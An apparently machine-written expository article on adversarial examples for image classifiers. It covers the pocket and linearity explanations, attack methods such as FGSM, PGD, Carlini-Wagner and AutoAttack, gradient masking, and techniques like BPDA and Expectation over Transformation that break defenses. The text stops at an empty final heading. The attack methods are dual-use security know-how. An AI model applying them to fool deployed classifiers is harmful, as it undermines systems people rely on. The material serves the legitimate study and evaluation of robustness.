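# How early explanations of adversarial examples shaped the first defenses

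## What adversarial examples are and how a defense against them is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, someone changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now labels it as something else, for example an ostrich. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Two competing explanations soon followed, and each led to its own line of defenses.

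### Classifiers and the input gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel intensities x, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and returns a probability for each class. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

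Training requires a measure of the network's error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99 and rises to 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Training changes the network's weights, often millions of them, in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images.

The same calculus also works on the image. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. The signs of this gradient show an attacker, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss.

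Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST contains grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and is by far the hardest of the three.

### The discovery

A network that recognizes new photographs well ought to tolerate a tiny change to one of them, because a tiny change does not alter what the photograph shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption by searching for the smallest change that would overturn a classification. For an image x and a wrong label l, they posed the problem

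minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Here r is the change, ‖r‖₂ its length, and f the label that the classifier assigns. The last condition is the "box", which keeps x + r a valid image. The condition on the label makes the problem hard, since a label either flips or does not and gives an optimizer nothing to follow on the way. So they replaced it with a loss that falls gradually as the network moves toward l:

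minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), within the same box.

The constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets relative to the misclassification. For a given c, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its successive gradients. They searched over c for the smallest change that still produced the label l. Because neural networks are not convex, the result is approximate, and a smaller change may exist.

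The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network, including small digit classifiers and AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. At the same time, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who were working on computer security, used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks. They published this work as a conference paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, in 2013 and posted it online four years later.

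### Measuring the change and the damage

Whether a change is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, which is 0.1 times the square root of 784. Turning one black pixel white produces a change of 1 under both norms. The first change is smaller under L-infinity but larger under L2, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly, but researchers have mostly kept using them.

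Early papers tended to report distortion, the average size of the smallest change that makes a model err. Szegedy and colleagues computed it per pixel, as the square root of Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n with n = 784, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by 28. Their digit networks with two hidden layers failed at a distortion of about 0.06. A linear classifier trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights failed at 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits. Because a model can achieve a high distortion while classifying ordinary inputs poorly, distortion should be reported alongside accuracy on unaltered inputs.

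Later papers mostly fix a perturbation budget, epsilon, and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within that budget. The usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses these budgets. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy as the standard benchmark, and warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to how the tester configures the attack.

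That sensitivity arises because robust accuracy is only an upper bound. When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one, and robust accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. Although an attacker needs to find only one adversarial example, a defender has to show that none exists within the budget.

### Attackers and their tools

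In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including any defense, and can compute the input gradient directly. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target. This works because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused a 5.9% error rate on a network with the same layout trained on the other half. The error rate rose to 43% when they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, while random noise of that larger size caused an error rate below 3%.

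Transfer attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against their strongest white-box attack.

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defense after every detail of that defense is final. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that anyone proposing a defense should include an attempt at such an attack. This is because a defense has to withstand attacks that nobody has written yet, and testing it against older attacks gives little evidence that it can.

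For white-box testing the workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient, α a small step size, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size epsilon and stops.

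Like the 2013 attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model output the attacker's chosen label. Its L2 form minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), where x is the input, δ is the change, and g is the largest other logit minus the chosen label's logit, or zero if that difference is negative. A binary search finds a suitable c.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with no settings for testers to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found that robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage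 points lower for 13.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Xie and colleagues note that a full run often takes longer than training the model. AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, and Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test for new defenses.

### Gradient masking

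All but one of these tools follow a gradient, so a defense can look strong just by making the gradient unusable. For example, suppose an input has a single pixel, x. The model's loss rises steadily with x, and its label changes from right to wrong when the model receives 0.5 or more. The original input is 0.43, so an attacker has to raise it by at least 0.07.

If a defense rounds the input to the nearest tenth before the model receives it, the loss becomes a staircase, flat on every step with jumps in between. At 0.43 the slope is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to move in and finds no adversarial example. But an input just above 0.45 rounds up to 0.5, which flips the label, so the nearest adversarial example is now only 0.02 away. A test with PGD would count the defense as a success even though it made the model easier to fool.

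This state, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain nearby, is gradient masking. It does not take a staircase. Defensive distillation, an early and much-noticed defense, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It also made the logits very large. With large logits p_y sits almost exactly at 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

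(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i, with z for the logits),

then has only near-zero factors in it. A computer rounds them to zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down inside a standard attack, made two other minor changes, and fooled the network on 96.4% of digit images. The attack that now bears their names succeeded on every image.

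In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR, a leading conference, that all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Testers can look for signs of masking. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a transfer attack better than a white-box attack. Random search may find adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always reach 100% success, because it can replace the image with another, so a lower rate means the attack isn't working properly.

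Athalye and colleagues also supplied two general remedies. The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, handles operations that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defended model forward unchanged, but in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces such an operation with a smooth function that gives nearly the same output. Rounding returns roughly the number it received, so in the one-pixel example the attacker can use g(x) = x, which has slope 1. An attacker at 0.43 takes the model's slope at the rounded value 0.4, finds that it is positive, and moves right across 0.45. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well worked far worse, or not at all.

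The second remedy, Expectation over Transformation, is for defenses that use randomness. If a model randomly resizes its input or switches off some of its units, the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over several draws and follows the result, which approximates the gradient of the model's average behavior. One ICLR defense randomly set units to zero, and its creators had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten draws per step and fixed a numerical instability reduced the defense's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

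### How the early defenses were tested

Most early defenses were not tested this way. Their creators tried them against weak attacks, or against strong ones that took no account of the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses that had faced an adaptive attack at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Their creators' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

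By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's results also bear on the 2020 paper's claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AI agents working from a defense's paper and code broke 37% of the real research implementations in the benchmark, and 87% of a set that its creators had rewritten as exercises. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, reports that masking still occurs under some settings, even in an established form of adversarial training. A robustness figure from 2015 is therefore a different kind of evidence from one that has held up against AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, even if both have the same label and epsilon.

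The first defenses followed from two rival explanations for adversarial examples. When Szegedy and colleagues reported the discovery, they proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions of input space that ordinary data and random noise almost never reach (the pocket view). A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that networks behave almost linearly in their inputs, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output (the linearity view).

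## The view that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of input space

A network can recognize a car photographed from an angle that appears in no training photograph, even though the new image differs greatly from the training images pixel by pixel. Researchers attributed this ability to generalize far from the training data to the network's many layers. They assumed that the network also generalizes close to the data, giving the correct class a high probability for every input within a small enough radius of a training image. Many older classification methods also rely on this assumption, called local smoothness. Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their adversarial examples that it does not hold for deep networks.

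"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of input space that an optimizer reaches easily but random sampling rarely finds. This would explain how a network could label new images well and still misclassify images very close to each of them.

Their main evidence was a comparison with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by an independent random amount. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.063 cut a digit network's accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits barely readable, but the network classified 51% of them correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, also larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors in two of their networks.

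### The rational-number analogy

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. The rationals are dense, meaning that one lies between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being rational. Similarly, adversarial examples might almost never appear in a test set even though one lies near virtually every test image.

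Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier whose errors lie in such rare pockets. It labels each irrational number with its own sign, "+" or "−", and each rational number with the opposite sign. It separates positive from negative without error on numbers drawn at random, but it gets rational numbers wrong, and there is a rational number arbitrarily close to each number drawn.

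No ordinary network can behave exactly this way, because its outputs vary continuously with its input. If it classifies an image correctly by some margin, it also classifies everything within some small distance of that image correctly. Likewise, an adversarial example has neighbors that get the same wrong label, so a pocket always has some volume. The analogy can hold only approximately, with pockets thin enough for random sampling to miss and common enough for one to lie near every image. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur, and left the question to later research.

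Tanay and Griffin objected that the analogy includes no mechanism to explain why training on ordinary images would produce such a strange rule. The 2013 paper pointed only to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks.

### Three claims inside one view

Later readers ran together three claims, each of which suggests a different defense.

- The pockets are small and scattered. A random nudge should then knock an adversarial image out of its pocket, so a defender can add noise to the input or blur it.
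- Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin set of inputs on or near which natural data lie. A defender can then clean the input by moving it back toward the manifold, or detect that it is off-manifold and reject it.
- The learned function is too steep, so a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A defender can then penalize the slope during training.

The claims are independent, because a function can be steep without having pockets, and the region off the data manifold that the model mislabels may be very large.

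### The size of the pockets

A network can make no errors in the noise experiment even if the regions it labels wrongly are vast, because the input space has so many dimensions. One of the digit networks that made no errors under noise of 0.1 has adversarial examples at an average distortion of 0.065, or 1.8 in the L2 norm. Suppose that the boundary at that distance is a flat plane and that the network mislabels everything beyond it, which is half of all space. The noise moves a digit by about 2.8, farther than the distance to the plane, but it spreads that movement over 784 dimensions. In the one direction that leads straight to the plane, the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.1, so it would have to be 18 standard deviations from its mean to push the digit across.

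Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a general version. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input with n dimensions, and a tester draws points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, the probability that a point falls beyond the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. The bound is then below 10⁻¹⁹² when δ is twice ε, and about one in ten million when δ is ten times ε.

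They also tested networks trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the typical pair of classes, a gradient attack fooled the network on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. Changes up to twice as long as the adversarial one flipped the label at least once for only 0.17% of the images. Changes up to ten times as long did so for 41%, much more than the bound for a flat boundary allows. Either the attack had overestimated the distance to the boundary, or the wrongly labeled regions are easier to hit than a half-space. Neither explanation supports the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Adding noise to the training images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

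In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) probed these pockets by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 samples per image at each noise level. To remove the wrong label reliably, they needed noise considerably stronger than the change that had produced the adversarial image, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable. Gu and Rigazio had already reported in 2014 that the pockets are relatively large.

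Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, departed furthest from the view that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They studied the set of all inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a chosen class with a probability above 90%. They started from images of pure noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed that level. The resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The number was lower in more robust networks, falling to about 250.

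This result comes partly from the method. Noise images already vary in every dimension, so if the search moves them only a short way, the end points will also vary in every dimension. The experiment is stronger evidence that each class region lies close to any random image than that the region is thick. It therefore supports one half of the rational-number analogy, the idea that a wrong label is never far away.

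### From pockets to the data manifold

The 2013 paper does not claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues placed the pockets "in the manifold", just after mentioning "the manifold represented by the network". This phrase most naturally refers to the surface that the network's output traces as its input varies, not the set of natural images. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, quoted the sentence but added "data" before "manifold". *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) also put the pockets in the data manifold. Read literally, that would make adversarial examples unusual pieces of natural data, the opposite of the off-manifold claim.

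Tanay and Griffin proposed an early off-manifold account of adversarial examples in 2016. Training and test images occupy only a thin part of input space, but the boundary between two classes extends beyond it. If the boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data, a short step off the data crosses it. This can happen even with a flat boundary, so the account does not require rare pockets.

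Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, added an account of how training creates such a boundary. The natural images can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue points on it for two classes. In the dimpled manifold model, the trained boundary is a second sheet lying almost against the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. Early in training, in the "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the image sheet. In the slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow dents, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

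The boundary takes this shape because training checks its position only on the image sheet. If the network's output changes rapidly in the vertical direction, the boundary can put every cluster on the correct side with gentle bends, whereas vertical walls would need sharp ones. But the same rapid change leaves every image a short vertical step from the wrong class. In this model, the changes look like noise because they point away from the sheet, while real images of the other class lie along it. Vast regions above and below the sheet contain inputs that the network labels confidently even though they don't look like anything. Adversarial examples therefore still lie off the manifold in this model, but not in small pockets.

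Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so clinging explains only part of why the boundary is close to the images.

They also ran PGD with each step confined either to the manifold or to the directions perpendicular to it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The attack needed changes only 1% to 3% larger than an unrestricted attack did when its steps were perpendicular to the manifold, but several times larger when its steps were confined to the manifold.

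| Dataset | Estimated manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Length of on-manifold change relative to an unrestricted one | Ratio expected if the gradient favored no direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column weakens the result. Nearly all directions in input space are off-manifold, so an attack confined to the manifold can use only a small part of the gradient, whatever the network has learned. For a function that is roughly linear near the image, the expected penalty is the square root of the ratio between the dimensions of the input space and the manifold. The actual penalty was larger than this only on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that off-manifold directions are enough for an attack, but it gives only weak evidence that training makes networks especially sensitive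 to them.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses images from a known generating process, so it doesn't have to estimate the manifold. An attack on the pixels cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and nearly all the resulting adversarial examples were off-manifold. An attack confined to the manifold had limited effect. But Shamir and colleagues' own attacks produced on-manifold adversarial examples, so not all adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

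### A mechanism that can be proved

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved where off-manifold weakness comes from in one simple kind of network. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* studies networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. Each hidden neuron has a weight vector w and outputs max(0, w·x). For each training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x, so training changes w only along the data subspace, and the part of w perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value.

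On ordinary data this leftover part has no effect, since its product with any input in the subspace is zero. Once an attacker adds a perpendicular change, it affects the output. With high probability, the gradient in the perpendicular directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m hidden neurons are active for the input and ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the data. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are perpendicular, this is about 0.47. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single small perpendicular change can flip the label of many inputs. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the problem.

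That second theorem requires far more perpendicular dimensions than neurons. It covers only networks with fewer than ten hidden neurons at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Real images also lie only roughly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance.

Another possible explanation is high-dimensional geometry, which does not depend on training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about images drawn from a cube with one dimension per pixel. As the number of dimensions grows, it becomes almost certain that any classifier either misclassifies a given image or can be fooled by a change that is small compared with the distance between typical images. The theorem assumes that no class packs its images too densely into any part of the cube. Data on a thin manifold violate that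 assumption, so this explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

### Bounding the slope of each layer

Szegedy and colleagues themselves examined the steepness claim. They used the Lipschitz constant of each layer, which is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For layer k it is the smallest number L_k such that, for every input x and every change r,

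‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖,

where φ_k is the function that the layer computes. A change passes through the layers in turn, so the product of their constants bounds the stretch of a network with K layers:

L = L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector, and sets negative values to zero. The last two operations cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so L_k is at most the largest singular value of W, which is the maximum factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, cannot increase the distance either.

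"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The first layer alone can nearly triple a change, and the bounds for all eight layers multiply to about 790,000.

A small L would guarantee robustness. If the correct class leads every other class by 10 in the logits, no change shorter than 10/(√2·L) can alter the label. With L at 790,000, that guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.000009, far less than one brightness step in one pixel. But a large L does not prove that adversarial examples exist. A change is amplified by the full product only if it leaves each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which may never happen. Szegedy and colleagues suggested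 penalizing each layer's bound during training but reported no experiment with it.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues did test a second proposal, which was to search for the pockets during training because random variation might miss them. Image classifiers were commonly trained on shifted or otherwise deformed copies of their images, but the researchers considered this inefficient because the copies resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training. They compared their search to hard-negative mining in computer vision, in which a developer finds training examples the model gets wrong, gives them more weight, and trains the model again.

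"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes training a network on the MNIST training set mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, a random part of which was continually replaced with new ones. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of this size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

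The improvement appeared only when they also made adversarial changes to each hidden layer's outputs and trained the layers above on the changed outputs. Changes to the higher layers seemed much more useful than changes to the pixels. All three error rates are for unaltered digits, so the experiment shows that the method improved ordinary accuracy but doesn't measure robustness.

Adversarial training came before the linearity view with which it is often associated. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credited the 2013 paper with the idea and noted that its slow L-BFGS search had made extensive experiments difficult. They contributed a much faster way to generate the examples.

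### Why the pockets would be shared

The pocket view has more trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between models than why they exist. If the pockets are thin, scattered accidents of one network's nonlinearity, another network should have its pockets elsewhere. Yet Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for two sigmoid networks, each with two hidden layers, and these examples caused error rates of 29% and 38% in a linear classifier with no hidden layers. The linear classifier's error rate on the unaltered training digits was about 7%. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their Lipschitz analysis does not explain transfer.

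Tabacof and Valle replied that large pockets in different networks would overlap. A second network with a slightly different boundary is likely to mislabel an adversarial image that lies deep inside the first network's wrongly labeled region. This explanation is inconsistent with the claim that the pockets are small, and it depends on the two networks having similar boundaries.

Shamir and colleagues suggested that different networks' decision boundaries are similar because they stay close to the same image manifold, but they named transfer as the main problem their model leaves open. The mechanism that Melamed and colleagues proved does not explain transfer, because its harmful directions come from a network's random starting weights, and these directions would be almost unrelated in two networks with independent starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues considered transfer the most intriguing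 fact about adversarial examples and presented linearity as the first explanation of it.

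## The view that networks are too linear

The transfer of adversarial examples between models is easier to explain if the examples share a direction than if they sit at scattered points. Goodfellow and colleagues got this idea from studying a linear classifier, the simplest vulnerable model. It has no hidden layers, so strong nonlinearity cannot be the cause of its vulnerability.

### Many small changes in a dot product

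A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. This gives a score, or activation, equal to the dot product w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes wᵢηᵢ, which is largest when ηᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best change is therefore η = ε·sign(w). If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, this change raises the score by

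ε·m·n.

The budget ε limits how much each pixel can change and stays the same for larger images, but the rise in the score grows with the number of pixels.

For a 784-pixel MNIST image, an average weight size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.25, the chosen change shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. In a two-class model that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a shift of 9.8 can move the model from 99.3% confidence in one class to 99.3% confidence in the other. If the attacker picked the sign of each pixel's change at random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35. This cancellation explains, without relying on pockets, why networks tolerate random noise so well.

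Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the rest of the picture is much stronger. They explained that a classifier should ignore such a signal if it changes every pixel by less than 1/255 of the full brightness range, because an ordinary image file cannot record differences that small.

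### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers designed these units to behave linearly because that makes networks easier to train. Sigmoid units squeeze their input to between 0 and 1 and saturate, or flatten out, at both ends. But developers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the middle of the range, where the curve is nearly straight.

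If a network is nearly linear around an image x, its loss J satisfies

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ(x).

The last term is again a dot product, with the input gradient in place of the weights. By the same reasoning as before, the most damaging change within the budget is

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It is exact for the two-class linear model above. For a deep network, it works only as well as the linear approximation holds over a step of size ε, so Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence for their explanation.

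| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

People can still read the digits at a budget of 0.25 because almost every MNIST pixel is close to black or white. But the budget is large. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, while the L-BFGS search needed an average of only 1.8 on one of the 2013 digit networks. FGSM's success at this size shows that the signs of the gradient point in a damaging direction, but it doesn't show that the network is close to linear.

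Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's ten logits as they moved an image of a 4 forward and backward along the FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε rather than the narrow range expected from a small pocket. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight segments had to appear, and only their length is informative. The plot also covers only one image.

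### Why different models make the same mistakes

If the loss is nearly linear, an attacker needs only a large enough ε and a direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient. Many directions meet this condition, so a change made for one model will also fool a second model if their gradients point in roughly similar directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the gradients are similar because neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data because it generalizes. The resemblance would also explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

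To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network's units respond only to inputs near a stored center, which makes it much less linear. When the maxout network was wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap came from the models' different error rates, so the researchers then counted only the images that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong. On those, the softmax classifier gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

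The gap of 30 percentage points supports the linearity view, but the RBF figure is also high, since a model choosing at random among nine wrong labels would match only about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behavior. It could also come from the digits, because almost any model is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded only that linear behavior explains a significant share of the common errors.

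### Generative training and ensembles

Goodfellow and colleagues tested two rival explanations. The first was that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to separate the classes and never learn what real inputs look like. A generative model does learn this, so they tested one that also classifies digits, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine with an error rate of 0.88%. An attacker can compute gradients through its whole classification procedure, so the test applied to the generative model itself and not to a separate classifier on top of it. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate to 97.5%. This shows that generative training is not enough by itself, although they allowed that another form of it might help.

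The second rival explanation was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of this idea on an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, whose predictions were averaged. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one, so the other eleven offered almost no protection.

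The linearity view easily explains this. An average of linear functions is also linear, and averaging removes only the parts of the weight vectors that differ between networks. The result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets peculiar to one network. But the twelve networks had the same design and training set, so some other shared weakness, such as a boundary that always lies close to the images, would explain the result equally well.

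### Two remedies and the difficulty of training

The linearity view suggests two kinds of defense. A developer can keep the architecture and train the model to correctly classify the examples that FGSM finds, which is a form of adversarial training. A developer can also replace the nearly linear units with less linear ones, such as units that saturate or RBF units, whose confidence drops sharply when an attack fools them.

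Correcting the model makes sense only if it has hidden layers. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around every training image and also give different outputs for different images, but a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that does both, although training may not find it.

Replacing the units has a cost, which the chain rule of calculus makes clear. Suppose a hidden layer computes h = φ(Wx), where φ is the response curve of its units, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Then

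gradient for the weights: (φ′(Wx) ⊙ g)xᵀ

gradient for the input: Wᵀ(φ′(Wx) ⊙ g),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both expressions contain φ′, the slope of the units. A sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at its center but only 0.0066 when its input is 5. A saturated unit therefore blocks small changes to the image, but it also blocks the signal that training relies on. In the words of Goodfellow and colleagues, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They hoped that better optimization methods would eventually make more nonlinear networks trainable. Slopes near zero also cause gradient masking.

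### Behavior away from the data

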